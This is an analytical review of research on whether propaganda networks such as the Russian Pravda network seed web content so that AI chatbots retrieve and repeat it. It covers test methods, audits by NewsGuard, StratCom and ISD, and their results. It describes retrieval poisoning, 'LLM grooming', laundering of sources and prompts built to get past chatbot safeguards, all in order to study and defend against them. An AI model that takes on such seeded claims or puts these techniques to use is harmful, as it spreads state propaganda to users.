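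Measuring the effect of pages about real subjects requires a control group. *User First Intelligence* (2026) describes a site that published a page for each of 372 geographic codes. Because no codes were left unpublished for comparison, the paper does not claim that publishing a page had any effect. The site could have tested for one by publishing only half the pages, chosen at random.

A before-and-after comparison takes fewer resources and works on real campaigns, but engines and their audiences change in the meantime. Martinez describes a website that edited some of its pages to attract AI citations. Visits from ChatGPT then rose 5.7-fold, but visits to the unedited pages also rose 3.5-fold because ChatGPT was growing. Taking pages down also does not quickly restore the earlier state. Liu and colleagues deleted their articles after 11 days, and some engines were still citing them on day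 15.

Researchers can use matched control claims without publishing anything themselves. They ask about claims that a real campaign spread and similar claims that it did not, on the same days and in the same style. Similar claims are hard to find because propagandists choose claims that already have some appeal or coverage. If the control claims are duller or less well known, researchers will mistake the effect of existing popularity for an effect of the campaign. Measuring both sets before and after the campaign, and subtracting the change in the controls from the change in the seeded claims, would remove any constant difference between them. But researchers would need to know about the campaign before it starts, and outsiders rarely do.

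Simulated search results give the cleanest comparison, since researchers can run the same question with and without the seeded text. Simulations differ in how much of the chain they include:

- *CITECHOICE* (2026) has a model answer from saved copies of pages, so it tests only the writing of the answer.
- *Characterizing Adversarial GEO via Implicit Brand Injection* (2026) changes one sentence of an article in a controlled collection and measures separately whether the system retrieves the passage and whether the answer names the brand.
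- Zhang and colleagues used live search results and altered a page's text only when the agent's own search found that page.

*Humanity's Last Choice* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses separate test conditions for giving a model its sources and for making it retrieve them. Even the most realistic of its three simulations assumes that a search engine would pick up the added text and that moderators would leave it online.

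Large collections of real citations can describe what engines cite, but they can't show on their own that seeding changed an answer. *What Drives Citations in Production Large Language Models?* (2026) examined two million citations and found that engines cite pages more often when their content closely matches the question. The paper warns that such pages may also be better in ways it did not measure. *From Citation Selection to Citation Absorption* (2026) accepts counts and comparisons as findings from this kind of data, but not explanations of mechanism or predictions about what an edit would cause.

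### The ethics of planting pages

Zhang and colleagues consider it unethical to publish false content on the live web for an experiment, because it pollutes information that other people rely on. They therefore could not test their attack on OpenAI's or Google's research agents, whose searches outsiders cannot intercept.

Guerra's and Liu's teams did publish, with safeguards. Both avoided naming real people and took their pages down afterwards. Liu and colleagues excluded health, finance, politics and public safety, watched for people resharing their articles, and reported their findings to all ten engines' providers. Guerra and colleagues allowed health, law and politics but tried to keep the claims harmless. However, one page suggested that audits of election technology enable hidden vote manipulation, which is uncomfortably close to existing rumours. No engine showed that page.

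Seeded content is also hard to clean up after an experiment. Liu and colleagues paid a marketing firm to publish posts about an invented research topic, and could only ask the firm and the platforms to remove them. Guerra and colleagues stopped OpenAI from training on their conversations with ChatGPT, but left their pages open to AI companies' crawlers, which may have kept copies.

Publishing a short-lived page about an imaginary gadget still seems justified as a way to learn how commercial engines behave, since no simulation can reproduce their private search systems. But limiting live experiments to such low-risk subjects means they don't test false medical advice or election rumours, where a changed answer would do the most harm.

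## The Pravda network and the claim that it grooms chatbots

The best-known suspected case of coordinated seeding is the Pravda network, a group of websites that republish pro-Russian news and propaganda in dozens of languages. Viginum, the French government agency that monitors foreign disinformation, exposed it in February 2024 under the name Portal Kombat. Viginum found that TigerWeb, an IT company in Russian-occupied Crimea, runs the sites, according to NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025). TigerWeb's owner, Yevgeny Shevchenko, used to work for a company that built websites for Crimea's Russian-backed government. Pravda means "truth" in Russian. The network is separate from Pravda.ru, which has a different owner.

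The network's software copies posts from Russian state media such as RT and TASS, from pro-Kremlin Telegram channels and from official websites, translates them, and publishes the results on many sites at once. The network produces no articles of its own, and nobody seems to check the translations. The American Sunlight Project's *A Pro-Russia Content Network Foreshadows the Automated Future of Info Ops* (2025) reproduces a Chinese article that spells BRICS as "BRIKS", an error that comes from the Russian spelling.

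Counts of the sites vary with how a site is defined. The American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit that studies disinformation, found 182 web addresses in early 2025, up from the five that Viginum first identified. Many redirected to one another, so the project counted 97 distinct sites. NewsGuard counted 150, including about 40 Russian-language sites aimed at Ukrainian cities and regions, which the American Sunlight Project treats as a sister network. By November 2026, the Finnish company CheckFirst had collected more than 15 million articles from 88 sites in 47 languages (Nelly P., 2026, *Introducing our new Pravda network dataset*). Its previous dataset held just over 7 million. The European Union sanctioned TigerWeb and its founder in July 2025, but the sites kept publishing.

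The most quoted figure for the network's output, 3.6 million articles in 2024, is an extrapolation. The American Sunlight Project picked ten sites at random, counted what each published in 48 hours in January or February 2025, and scaled the average up to 97 sites and a full year. The ten counts ranged from 3 to 1,112, and one site supplied more than half the total. With so few sites and such a wide range, the standard error is about half the size of the estimate. In its announcement, the project gave a more cautious "at least 3 million". Still, the true figure was probably higher, because the sample missed some of the busiest sites. The site aimed at the United States published 3,474 articles in 48 hours, more than all ten sampled sites together. The network reportedly reached 23,000 articles a day in May 2025, a rate of more than 8 million a year.

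Hardly anyone reads the Pravda network's sites. The American site had 955 visits in December 2024, lasting 29 seconds on average. The median Telegram channel linked from the sites had 8 subscribers, and none of the network's 12 working accounts on X had more than 57 followers.

### The grooming argument

This mismatch between output and readership led the American Sunlight Project to suggest that the network was writing for machines. In its February 2025 report, the project coined the term "LLM grooming" for mass publication meant to make language models more likely to reproduce a chosen narrative. EU DisinfoLab names Sophia Freuden as the report's primary author. The project was mainly concerned with training data. NewsGuard took up the term the week after the report and wrote that the network was infiltrating "retrieved data", but it also described how propaganda could saturate training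 data.

The distinction soon got lost. Meduza (2025), a Russian news site in exile, reported that the articles had entered chatbots' training data, a claim NewsGuard's audit had not tested. In October 2026, the head of Ukraine's drone forces was still warning that Russia floods chatbots with millions of fake articles so that the chatbots repeat Kremlin narratives as fact, according to Mukhina (2026).

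The full argument has five premises:

1. The network's intended audience is machines.
2. Its pages enter web crawls and search indexes.
3. Chatbots retrieve the pages when they answer questions.
4. Chatbots repeat false claims because of those pages.
5. The effect is broad, rather than confined to a few obscure questions.

If the pages instead influence a chatbot through training, its developer has to train on them. The chatbot does not need to retrieve them, but the other premises still have to hold.

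### Whether machines are the intended audience

The American Sunlight Project concluded that the network's most likely audience was automated systems, including the crawlers that collect training data. Its main evidence is that the sites are hard for people to use. They have no search function, photos and videos overlap, and home pages often stop scrolling. The project saw no sign that the operators were trying to attract more readers, although Russian propagandists spend heavily on human audiences elsewhere. Yet the operators worked on search engine optimization and kept creating copies of the same articles at new addresses. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), from the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), goes further and calls the network "almost certainly" intended to shape the responses of certain language models.

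Automation could explain most of this evidence. Once software exists to copy and translate articles, adding another site costs almost nothing, and the operator has little reason to repair broken pages or close sites without readers. The Basque-language site didn't appear to carry anything specific to Basque communities. On the American site, 20 of 100 articles published on 30 January 2025 were about an air accident in Washington the day before. Alyukov and colleagues observe that the network translates pro-Kremlin sources in bulk, whether or not Western media have covered the same subjects. That looks more like indiscriminate copying than a plan to plant particular claims where chatbots are weakest.

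Publishers have used search optimization for decades to reach people through search engines, so the network's use of it doesn't establish that chatbots are the target. The American Sunlight Project itself proposes two other motives that involve human readers. The operators may want to saturate the web so that more people see their message, or make the message seem to come from many independent sources, since people are more likely to believe a claim they have seen several times. The project says the operators could have all three motives at once.

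Money is another possible motive. Alyukov and colleagues note that Kremlin disinformation campaigns often exaggerate their influence to justify their budgets. A count of millions of articles would look good in a report to funders even if no person or machine read them. This explanation is plausible, but they offer no evidence about TigerWeb's finances.

The project also argues from timing, dating the network to February 2023, three months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. But elsewhere the same report gives early 2022, and NewsGuard gives April 2022. The earlier dates may refer to the wider group of sites that Viginum called Portal Kombat. If the same operators were already copying articles in bulk in 2022, though, they can't have invented the method with chatbots in mind.

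The most explicit statement of intent comes from John Mark Dougan, an American fugitive who produces propaganda in Moscow. At a roundtable there in January 2025, he said that pushing Russian narratives could "change worldwide AI". But Dougan is known for a separate set of fake local news sites, and NewsGuard gives no evidence that he has any say in how the Pravda network operates. The network's operators probably do want machines to read their pages, but the evidence can't show whether they had chatbots in mind or just ordinary search engines.

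### Crawls, search indexes and links from Wikipedia

The evidence that crawlers collect the pages is much clearer. DFRLab found that the Common Crawl archive held 37 pages from the network's English-language site in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later. The site publishes a sitemap, a machine-readable list of its pages, which makes them easy to collect.

Even if all 40,000 pages were in just one of the archive's monthly crawls, which contains about 2 billion items, they would make up only one item in 50,000. DFRLab still expects them to skew future models' answers on subjects that matter to Russian foreign policy, especially in languages with less training text. DFRLab is right that the network's share of the text on a given subject matters more than its share of the whole archive. But developers remove duplicates, which should hurt this network more than most because it publishes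 the same articles repeatedly. The pages' presence in the archive is therefore weak evidence that they have influenced a model.

Search indexes must also contain at least some of the pages, because chatbots could not have linked to them otherwise. Links from other websites may have helped the pages get indexed. According to the American Sunlight Project, Viginum found Wikipedia articles that used the network as a source. The project expects news sites to quote the network as well. DFRLab suggests that Common Crawl began collecting more of the English site in late 2024 because its crawler had given the domain a higher rating. Links from other websites could be one reason for the higher rating, though DFRLab did not test this.

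A chatbot can also get the claim from a Wikipedia article that cites the network. Wikipedia is generally a trustworthy source, and blocking the network's own domains would not stop the claim from reaching the chatbot this way. But Wikipedia's editors can remove such citations, and Wikipedia marks its outgoing links so that search engines can ignore them when ranking pages. The American Sunlight Project does not say how many citations there were, so their effect could be anywhere from negligible to substantial.

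### NewsGuard's audit of March 2025

The main evidence that chatbots retrieve and repeat the network's material is an audit that NewsGuard published in March 2025. NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread since April 2022. One claim was that Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, had banned Donald Trump's social network, Truth Social. Another was that Zelensky had spent Western military aid on a mountain retreat that Hitler used to visit. The chatbots were ChatGPT-4o, Gemini, Copilot, Claude, Meta AI, Grok, Perplexity, Mistral's le Chat, Inflection's Pi and You.com's Smart Assistant.

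NewsGuard put each claim to each chatbot in three ways. An "innocent" prompt asked about the claim neutrally. A "leading" prompt assumed it was true and asked for details. A "malign actor" prompt was meant to make the chatbot produce misinformation, sometimes with instructions for getting around its safeguards. This gave 45 answers per chatbot and 450 in total.

| Outcome | Share of answers | Number of answers |
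|---|---|---|
| Repeated the false claim | 33.55% | 151 |
| Gave no substantive response | 18.22% | 82 |
| Debunked the claim | 48.22% | 217 |

An answer counted as repeating the claim if it presented the claim as fact or added only a caveat urging caution. All ten chatbots did this at least once. Seven of the eight that show their sources linked to the network. Together, 56 answers, or 12 percent, linked to 92 different articles from the network. When NewsGuard asked why Zelensky had banned Truth Social, six chatbots accepted the premise, and one supported its explanation with three articles from the network's Trump-themed site. There was no ban, because the app had never been available in Ukraine.

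### A second test with a very different result

Alyukov and colleagues ran their test on 22 April 2025 and published it that October. They used 13 questions. Five came from NewsGuard's report, and three were about well-known Kremlin claims, such as whether NATO forces are fighting in Ukraine. The other five were about details that the researchers had found only in the network's stories, such as 13 laboratories in Armenia where the Pentagon supposedly develops biological weapons. They asked each chatbot (ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Copilot and Grok-2) every question four times from Manchester and four times from Bern, which gave 416 answers.

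Only 21 answers (5 percent) supported a false claim, and 34 (8 percent) cited a Pravda site. Four answers did both. Of the other 30 that cited the network, ten presented its story as one of several conflicting reports, and most of the rest called the claim unverified or linked it to disinformation. Only one identified the Pravda site itself as a source of disinformation.

Alyukov and colleagues show in their appendices that the citations were very unevenly distributed. Copilot produced 28 of them and Grok-2 the other six, while ChatGPT-4o and Gemini produced none. The 96 answers to questions about well-known claims contained no links to the network. All 34 citations came from five of the 13 questions, and on three of those Copilot cited the network every time. The 8 percent figure therefore comes from only five of the 52 combinations of question and chatbot. A different choice of obscure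 questions could easily have doubled or halved that figure.

Alyukov and colleagues conclude that chatbots cite the network because of data voids, subjects on which little reliable content exists, and not because of grooming. The two explanations partly overlap, since a network that publishes millions of articles will fill many data voids whether or not its operators are looking for them.

### Why one test found 33 percent and the other 5

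The biggest difference is probably in the prompts. Alyukov and colleagues asked plain yes-or-no questions, whereas a third of NewsGuard's prompts were malign, meaning that they tried to obtain misinformation. There were 150 malign prompts and 151 false answers, so in principle these prompts could account for nearly the whole result, and NewsGuard's report doesn't break the answers down by type of prompt. But the malign prompts can't have been the only problem, because four of the ten chatbots also repeated a false claim when NewsGuard asked neutrally whether fighters from Ukraine's Azov battalion had burned an effigy of Trump. NewsGuard's McKenzie Sadeghi told DW, the German broadcaster, that malign prompts were more likely to produce false information but that innocent and leading ones did so too.

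The scoring also differed. If a chatbot had written that Zelensky reportedly banned the app but that this was unconfirmed, NewsGuard would have counted the answer as misinformation. Alyukov and colleagues counted only answers that confirmed a claim.

The tests also covered different chatbots at different times. The second test left out six of NewsGuard's ten, including Perplexity and Claude. By late April, a chatbot that searched for one of the five borrowed questions could find NewsGuard's own article explaining that the claim was false. In its *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology*, NewsGuard says more generally that later replications produce different results because fact-checks appear, chatbots start citing them, and providers adjust their models.

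Alyukov and colleagues criticize NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of prompts or its coding scheme, for using obscure prompts designed to evade safety filters, and for mixing claims that chatbots repeated with claims they flagged as disinformation. The last criticism is only partly fair. Under NewsGuard's published rules, an answer that identifies the claim as misinformation counts as a debunk, but cautious and confident repetition are counted together.

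NewsGuard replies that its prompts reflect real use because some people want chatbots to support what they already believe, and propagandists use them to write false articles at scale. NewsGuard gives prompts to researchers on request. It doesn't publish separate scores for each chatbot because it considers the weakness industry-wide and doesn't want to draw attention to a single worst performer.

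Leading questions belong in a test of what users see because people often ask them. Malign prompts test a chatbot's safety, but a chatbot that fails by writing a false article on request may have used only the claim in the prompt, without ever having encountered the Pravda network. Because NewsGuard withheld the individual scores, readers also cannot check whether the chatbots that cited the network most repeated the most false claims. NewsGuard has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells data to AI companies. It promoted data filters as a remedy for planted disinformation in *Two Data Filters Appear Able to Protect LLMs from Russian ‘Infection’* (2025).

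### Whether the network caused the false answers

The best evidence that the network causes chatbots to repeat false stories is an answer that names it as the source. One chatbot in NewsGuard's audit attributed the effigy story to "an article on Pravda EN". It presumably wouldn't have made that attribution without the page, but it might have found the same story elsewhere, because the story came from a staged video by another Russian operation and the Pravda sites only republish. NewsGuard warns that blocking the network's sites would leave chatbots exposed to the same falsehoods from the original sources.

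NewsGuard's audit had no control claims, but the company's regular audits provide a rough substitute. They use the same three types of prompt and the same scoring rules, but test false claims from the news in general (NewsGuard, *AI False Claims Monitor*). Chatbots repeated these claims in 28 percent of answers in June 2025 (Talbot and Olson, *AI False Claims Monitor*, 2025), 20 percent in July (NewsGuard, *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor*, 2025), and 35 percent in August (NewsGuard, *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year*, 2025). The 33 percent for the Pravda network's claims is within this range. This comparison is far from a proper control, since the claims and dates differ and some of the other claims may also have been Russian. But if millions of articles had given the network's claims a large advantage, chatbots would probably have repeated them more often than false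 claims in general.

The second test also gives little support to a causal link. Of the 21 answers that supported a false claim, 17 did not cite the network. Gemini supported false claims most often, in 13.5 percent of its answers, but never cited a Pravda site. Copilot cited the network far more often and rarely supported its claims. Gemini may have used the network's pages without linking to them, so this doesn't rule out influence. Answers that cited the network supported false claims more often than the others, at 12 percent compared with 4 percent. But these answers mostly concerned obscure claims, which chatbots might have got wrong anyway.

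### How broad the effect is

NewsGuard's audit could not have shown what NewsGuard wrote in March 2025, that "massive amounts of Russian propaganda" were now part of the output of Western AI systems. The audit tested 15 claims chosen because the network had spread them, and the rate of false answers about those claims does not measure how often false claims appear in answers generally. Alyukov and colleagues argue that ordinary users will rarely see such content, because they would have to ask a very specific question about a poorly covered subject and the chatbot's safeguards would also have to fail. In later counts of the sources that chatbots cite, the network also accounts for only a small share.

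A narrow effect could still do harm. NewsGuard tests claims in the month they are spreading, when there may be few corrections for a chatbot to find. A false story about a candidate could affect an election even if chatbots repeated it only in the last days of the campaign.

Providers have since replaced the models in both tests, so neither result describes today's chatbots. NewsGuard's regular audits are more recent, but they don't isolate the Pravda network. Chatbots repeated false claims 18 percent of the time in August 2024 and 35 percent a year later. Between those audits, providers had made chatbots decline fewer questions and given them access to the web, according to Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025). NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor — January 2026* (2026) reports that eleven chatbots repeated false claims more than 28 percent of the time that month.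 NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor — May 2026* (2026) offers the results of a May audit in a report that readers must register to download. Each of these audits uses only ten claims, so the rate varies a lot between them.

NewsGuard ran its most relevant recent test with the American broadcaster NPR in July 2026. They took 15 false claims that Russia, China, Iran or aligned actors had spread since December 2025, and asked six chatbots two questions about each, one neutral and one that assumed the claim was true. The chatbots debunked the claims about three-quarters of the time, according to NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026). For example, all six rejected the premise when asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled.

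This apparently large improvement on the 48 percent debunk rate of March 2025 may partly reflect the lack of malign prompts in the new test. If none of the 150 malign prompts in the old audit led to a debunk, all 217 debunks came from the other 300 prompts, a rate of 72 percent. The chatbots may therefore have improved a great deal or hardly at all. The British think tank Demos found in July 2026 that some models were repeating Russian fakes more often than before, according to ZN.ua's *Дослідження*.

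NPR also ran the same questions through ordinary search engines, which the earlier audits had not done. It counted a search as a failure if every relevant link on the first page repeated the false claim uncritically, and a chatbot's answer as one if it didn't challenge the claim at all. Chatbots failed less often than search engines, and the two linked to state-controlled or state-aligned sites at mostly similar rates. The AI summaries above search results failed more often than the links below them. Google's summaries debunked most of the claims, while Bing's failed to debunk most of the claims for which they appeared. A Google spokesperson objected that such questions are rare and that many of the supposed failures included useful context and links.

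## State-backed sources in AI answers, by language and topic

The tests of the Pravda network started from the network's own stories, so they could not show how often state-backed sources appear in answers to ordinary political questions. Researchers at the NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence (StratCom), a Riga body that NATO accredits but does not command, made the largest attempt so far to measure this. They studied Latvia's parliamentary election of 3 October 2026. Latvia has a large Russian-speaking minority, so its voters put the same questions to chatbots in different languages.

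### Latvia's election in three languages

For *LLM grooming, measured* (2026), Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies collected 18,263 answers from Claude, Gemini, OpenAI's search service and Google's AI Overviews over ten weeks before and after the vote. They asked 54 questions in Latvian, Russian and English, on subjects ranging from voting procedures and candidates to history, minority rights and security. They counted the answers that cited at least one source owned or influenced by a hostile state. Propastop, an Estonian blog that tracks propaganda, summarizes the full report in *AI as a conduit for Russian propaganda* (2026) and also gives a narrower count, limited to sources that such states own.

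| Language of the question | Cited a source that a hostile state owns or influences | Cited a source that a hostile state owns |
|---|---|---|
| Russian | 34.6% | 17.8% |
| English | 9.8% | 6.6% |
| Latvian | 4.0% | 1.4% |

Whether a state "influences" an outlet is a matter of judgement. The hostile source that the engines cited most often was bb.lv, a Russian-language news site in Latvia, which the researchers included because they judged that it follows Kremlin narratives. Readers who doubt that label can use the narrower count, where the ratio of Russian to Latvian is about thirteen to one instead of nine to one.

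Each engine answered each question in each language about 28 times, so the number of questions matters more than the number of answers. Russian-language answers cited hostile sources more often than Latvian-language answers on 52 of the 54 questions, too consistent a pattern to be luck.

The 34.6 percent figure is less reliable than the gap between languages because it depends on which questions were asked. Hostile sources appeared most often in answers about history, language policy and minority rights. They appeared in as many as 80 percent of answers to the question of whether Latvia discriminates against Russian speakers. More questions about polling stations would presumably have lowered the average.

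The researchers ran a similar study during Sweden's 2026 election, with 13,476 answers in five languages. In Russian, 20.9 percent of answers cited hostile sources, compared with 0.1 percent in Swedish. The rates for Arabic and Somali were also below 1 percent, which suggests that something about Russian in particular leads engines to these sources, rather than a general weakness in minority languages.

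Answers to factual questions that the researchers could check were mostly accurate, and some of the citations look harmless. Claude, for example, described Latvia's electoral system using material from Russia's Central Election Commission, although Latvian authorities publish the same information. The clearer fault is poor disclosure, since only 5.4 percent of answers that cited the most frequently used hostile state media identified them as such. Disclosure matters much more for an account of how Latvia treats its Russian speakers than for the rules on counting votes.

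### Seeding or source selection

Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues conclude that the language differences come mainly from how the engines retrieve sources, not from coordinated interference. They base this partly on how much the engines differed. Gemini cited hostile sources in 57.5 percent of its Russian-language answers, Claude in 41.4 percent, Google's AI Overviews in 20 percent and OpenAI's search in 16.8 percent. In the narrower count, the highest rate was almost ten times the lowest. The supply of propaganda can't explain the differences between engines, because all four could draw on the same web, and Gemini and AI Overviews are both Google products.

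Some of the spread may come from the measure, though, because an engine that gives more links has more chances to include a bad one. If every link had a 5 percent chance of leading to a hostile source, 19 percent of answers with four links would contain at least one, and so would 54 percent of answers with fifteen. Two engines with the same rate of hostile links could therefore get very different results. Users who see fifteen links are still more likely to be shown a hostile source than users who see four.

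The ranking of engines also seems to change quickly. For *Which AI chatbots rely on Kremlin propaganda sources?* (2025), the Latvian investigative outlet Re:Baltica put four questions containing Kremlin messages to five free chatbots and found Gemini the "cleanest" and Grok the worst. About a year later, Gemini was the worst of the four engines StratCom tested. Re:Baltica's four questions are too few for a reliable ranking, though, and Google may have changed Gemini between the two tests.

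StratCom's other argument is that hostile citations did not increase before the election, as they might have if someone had been flooding the web to sway voters. This evidence is weaker than it seems. According to Daily Baltic's *Sārts says AI is making Russian influence operations more complex* (2026), Jānis Sārts, who heads the centre, has said that Russia now gives priority to larger countries, where its operations can have more effect. If Russia made no special effort in Latvia, the absence of a rise can't show what such an effort would have achieved. Propastop also reports that Claude almost completely stopped citing Sputnik Latvia and RIA Novosti, two Russian state outlets, shortly before the vote, which would lower the count just when a campaign might be raising it. Seeding at a steady pace for years would also produce no rise.

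The Pravda network supplied 1 percent of the hostile citations. If each Russian-language answer with any hostile citation had between one and three of them, and the network's share was the same in every language, links to the network would have appeared in roughly 0.3 to 1 percent of Russian-language answers. Most of the other hostile citations went to institutions that operate openly, such as Russia's foreign ministry, Sputnik and Russian state foundations, and to outlets like bb.lv.

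Sputnik and Russia's foreign ministry were publishing for Russian-speaking readers long before chatbots existed, so most of this material probably isn't coordinated seeding. An engine asked a question in Russian is likely to search for Russian-language pages, and Russian state bodies publish many of them. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues think Latvia's rate was higher than Sweden's because Russia has spent decades shaping the media that Russian speakers abroad use.

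It is harder to say whether data voids, which Alyukov and colleagues used to explain citations of the Pravda network, also contribute here. Hostile sources appeared most often on well-documented subjects, which seems to count against this explanation, but a subject can be well documented in Latvian and English and still have little independent coverage in Russian. The researchers' advice that public authorities publish reliable information in several languages makes most sense if data voids are at least part of the problem. If the main cause is how engines rank sources, they may not retrieve extra pages from the Latvian government.

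### Leading questions

How people word a question also affects which sources they get. In October 2025, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research group that studies extremism and disinformation, published a test of ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek (Maristany de las Casas, 2025, *Talking points*). For each of five subjects connected with the war in Ukraine, the researchers wrote a neutral question, a biased one that assumed a pro-Russian view, and a "malicious" one that demanded material to support such a view. They asked each chatbot all fifteen questions in five languages, which gave 300 answers.

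Russian state-attributed sources appeared in 18 percent of the answers. Official channels, state-controlled media such as RT, and outlets with hidden ties to the state all counted as state-attributed. The rate was 11 percent for neutral questions, 18 percent for biased ones and 24 percent for malicious ones. With 100 answers to each kind of question, the 13-point gap between neutral and malicious questions has a 95 percent interval of about 3 to 23 points. The true uncertainty is larger because there were only five different questions of each kind.

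The questions also differed in subject, not only in tone. On war crimes, the neutral question asked whether anyone was committing them in Ukraine, while the malicious one asked for a list of those committed by Ukrainians. Russian state media write about the second subject constantly, so even a polite request for the same list might have turned up more of their articles. The test shows that people who look for support for a Kremlin position are more likely to be given Kremlin sources, but it can't separate the effect of a hostile tone from that of a narrower subject.

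ChatGPT gave nearly three times as many Russian sources for malicious questions as for neutral ones, while Grok gave about the same number whatever the wording. Gemini gave the fewest, partly because it sometimes declined to answer biased or malicious questions. An Estonian study also found that propaganda-style prompts can still steer many AI systems, according to BNN's *Mākslīgā intelekta modeļi joprojām ir uzņēmīgi pret propagandu* (2026).

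Citations of Russian state-attributed sources also varied by topic. They appeared in nearly a quarter of the answers about Ukraine's military recruitment, and in 40 percent of Grok's answers on that topic. Questions about Ukrainian refugees produced the fewest such citations. Maristany de las Casas suggests that data voids could explain the differences, although Ukraine's recruitment problems have had plenty of coverage.

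ISD found that language made little difference, which looks like a contradiction of StratCom's result but isn't. Its five languages were English, Spanish, French, German and Italian. Russian sources appeared in 12 of 60 answers in both Spanish and Italian and in 9 of 60 in both French and German, a gap that could easily be chance. Nobody asked in Russian. If StratCom had left Russian out of its Swedish study, it would have found almost no difference between Swedish, Arabic and Somali either. (Language can also change what a model writes without changing its links. Samokhodskyi (2026), in *The AI lens of cognitive warfare*, reports that six models gave different accounts of the war depending on the language of the question.)

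The levels in the two studies can't be compared directly because ISD asked about a war that Russian state media cover every day, and two-thirds of its questions leaned towards Russia's side. However, the studies agree closely on the Pravda network. Only two of all the links that ISD's analysts collected led there.

### A sanctioned outlet that looks like a charity

*GEO for Geopolitics*, a July 2026 report by Miller, Perry and Devine for the think tank Demos, studied how five language models handled material from one known influence operation, the Foundation to Battle Injustice. The foundation presents itself as a human rights group. Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late leader of the Wagner mercenary company, founded it in 2021, and both the United States and the European Union have sanctioned it. Demos took 50 claims from ten of the foundation's articles and wrote prompts about them in English, French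 and German, according to Nilsson-Julien (2026), in *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet*. One claim was that Ukraine turns the bodies of dead soldiers into meat products.

The models gave about 3,000 answers, which Demos sorted by how they treated the claims:

- 16.6 percent served the operation's purpose, by endorsing a claim, repeating it uncritically or treating it as a legitimate part of a debate.
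- 30.9 percent dealt with the subject without telling the user that the source was under sanctions or illegitimate.
- 52 percent rejected or debunked the claim in some way.

All five models cited the foundation favourably at least once. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Mini, for instance, cited one of the foundation's articles as evidence for the story about human meat. The answers in the middle group, which contain neither support nor rebuttal, are the hardest to interpret. It would be wrong to add them to the first group and say that nearly half of the answers spread propaganda.

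flyingpenguin's *Haversack of RAG* objects that Demos had no control group, asked leading questions written by its own staff, and did not establish whether the models had retrieved the claims from the web or learned them in training. The lack of a control group is the most damaging objection, because without answers about equally lurid stories that nobody had published, the 16.6 percent can't be attributed to the foundation's articles.

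The objection about training is only partly right. *AI Manipulation* (Miller, 2026) reports that the answers contained 437 different links to the foundation's content, so the models must have retrieved at least some of it. But when an answer repeats a claim without a link, the claim could have come from either training or retrieval. flyingpenguin also finds it suspicious that NewsGuard once got the same 16.6 percent in a test about Australia. That is probably a coincidence, and the match would not show what was wrong with either test.

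Demos goes further and argues that the foundation set up its pages for machines to read. Miller writes that 98 percent of the audited pages let AI crawlers extract unlimited text and that the articles were full of statistics, confident wording and invented attributions. Both are weak evidence. As flyingpenguin points out, a common WordPress plugin allows unlimited extraction by default, and Demos's own release page has the same setting. The news sites BNN and Daily Baltic have it too. Propagandists also write confidently and invent sources to persuade human readers.

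The choice of models also limits the result. OpenAI told Euronews, the broadcaster that first reported the study, that the OpenAI model Demos tested had been retired and had been available only to developers, not in ChatGPT. Mistral similarly distinguished its raw models from its finished product. These are fair points about what the public sees, but many companies build their own chatbots on small, cheap models like these.

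### The fake Talarico video

None of these studies covers the first hours of a false story. On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, a video appeared online in which a supposed former student accused James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the US Senate, of misconduct. The accusation was false and the video was probably AI-generated. More than 850,000 people viewed it within a day, before X suspended the account that posted it. Jessica Brandt, a former US intelligence official, writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* that the network analysis company Graphika and others linked the video to Storm-1516, a Russian operation known for videos of fake whistleblowers.

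The next morning, Gemini, Google's AI Overviews and Microsoft's Copilot all repeated the false claim when NewsGuard asked whether anyone had accused Talarico of sexual abuse. "Yes" was technically correct, since the video did accuse him, but a useful answer would have added that the accusation was unsupported and came from an anonymous video. The same day, Lead Stories' *FAKE Video Shows Man Claiming to Be Ex-Student of Democratic Senate Nominee* (2026) reported that the man whose name the video used had said he was not the person in it.

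Both companies had announced safeguards for the election a month earlier. Brandt argues that they should make their chatbots warn users when information is scarce or poorly sourced, as many search engines do. She also doubts that Storm-1516 was aiming at chatbots. If it only wanted to reach people on X, it was not trying to seed AI answers. One morning's answers to one question also cannot show how many voters saw the claim in a chatbot's answer.

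The case exposes a gap in the larger studies. Google's AI Overview supported the false claim with links to pages that did not mention it, so counting citations of Russian sources would not have revealed a problem with the answer.

### Open propaganda or laundered claims

StratCom's and ISD's figures suggest that governments get more material into AI answers through media they run openly than through covert networks built to fool machines. If so, providers could solve much of the problem with a list of perhaps a few hundred well-known sites. Claude suddenly began citing two state outlets less often, which suggests such a change is technically easy.

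However, a link identifies only the last publisher of a claim. Maristany de las Casas describes an RT article that an Azerbaijani site had reposted. ChatGPT cited the repost alongside reputable sources when the researchers asked about war crimes by Ukrainians in Italian, Spanish and German. ISD's analysts recognized the article, but someone who checked only the web address against a list of Russian outlets would have missed it. The Demos researchers describe a related technique, "synthetic laundering", in which one source appears on many sites and so looks like several sources.

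Covert operations also use sites that researchers have not yet identified, so no list of state-backed sources includes them. According to Lawfare, ten leading models repeated stories linked to Storm-1516 in 31.75 percent of answers in NewsGuard's first audit, in July 2024, and failed to recognize invented newspapers such as the "Boston Times" as Russian propaganda. NewsGuard has since reported, based on a database of more than 400 false claims about the war, that Storm-1516 overtook Russia's official state media in spreading such claims.

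This reply has merit, but it doesn't work for the Pravda network, whose sites are well known and easy to count, and accounted for a tiny share of the links in both studies. It works better for operations like Storm-1516, which plant a story and rely on others to pass it on. Even there, most of the evidence comes from tests that ask about the operation's own stories, which almost guarantees high rates of repetition. The Global Disinformation Index, for example, chose subjects with little mainstream coverage and found that two models repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in about seven in ten answers (*Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs*, 2026).

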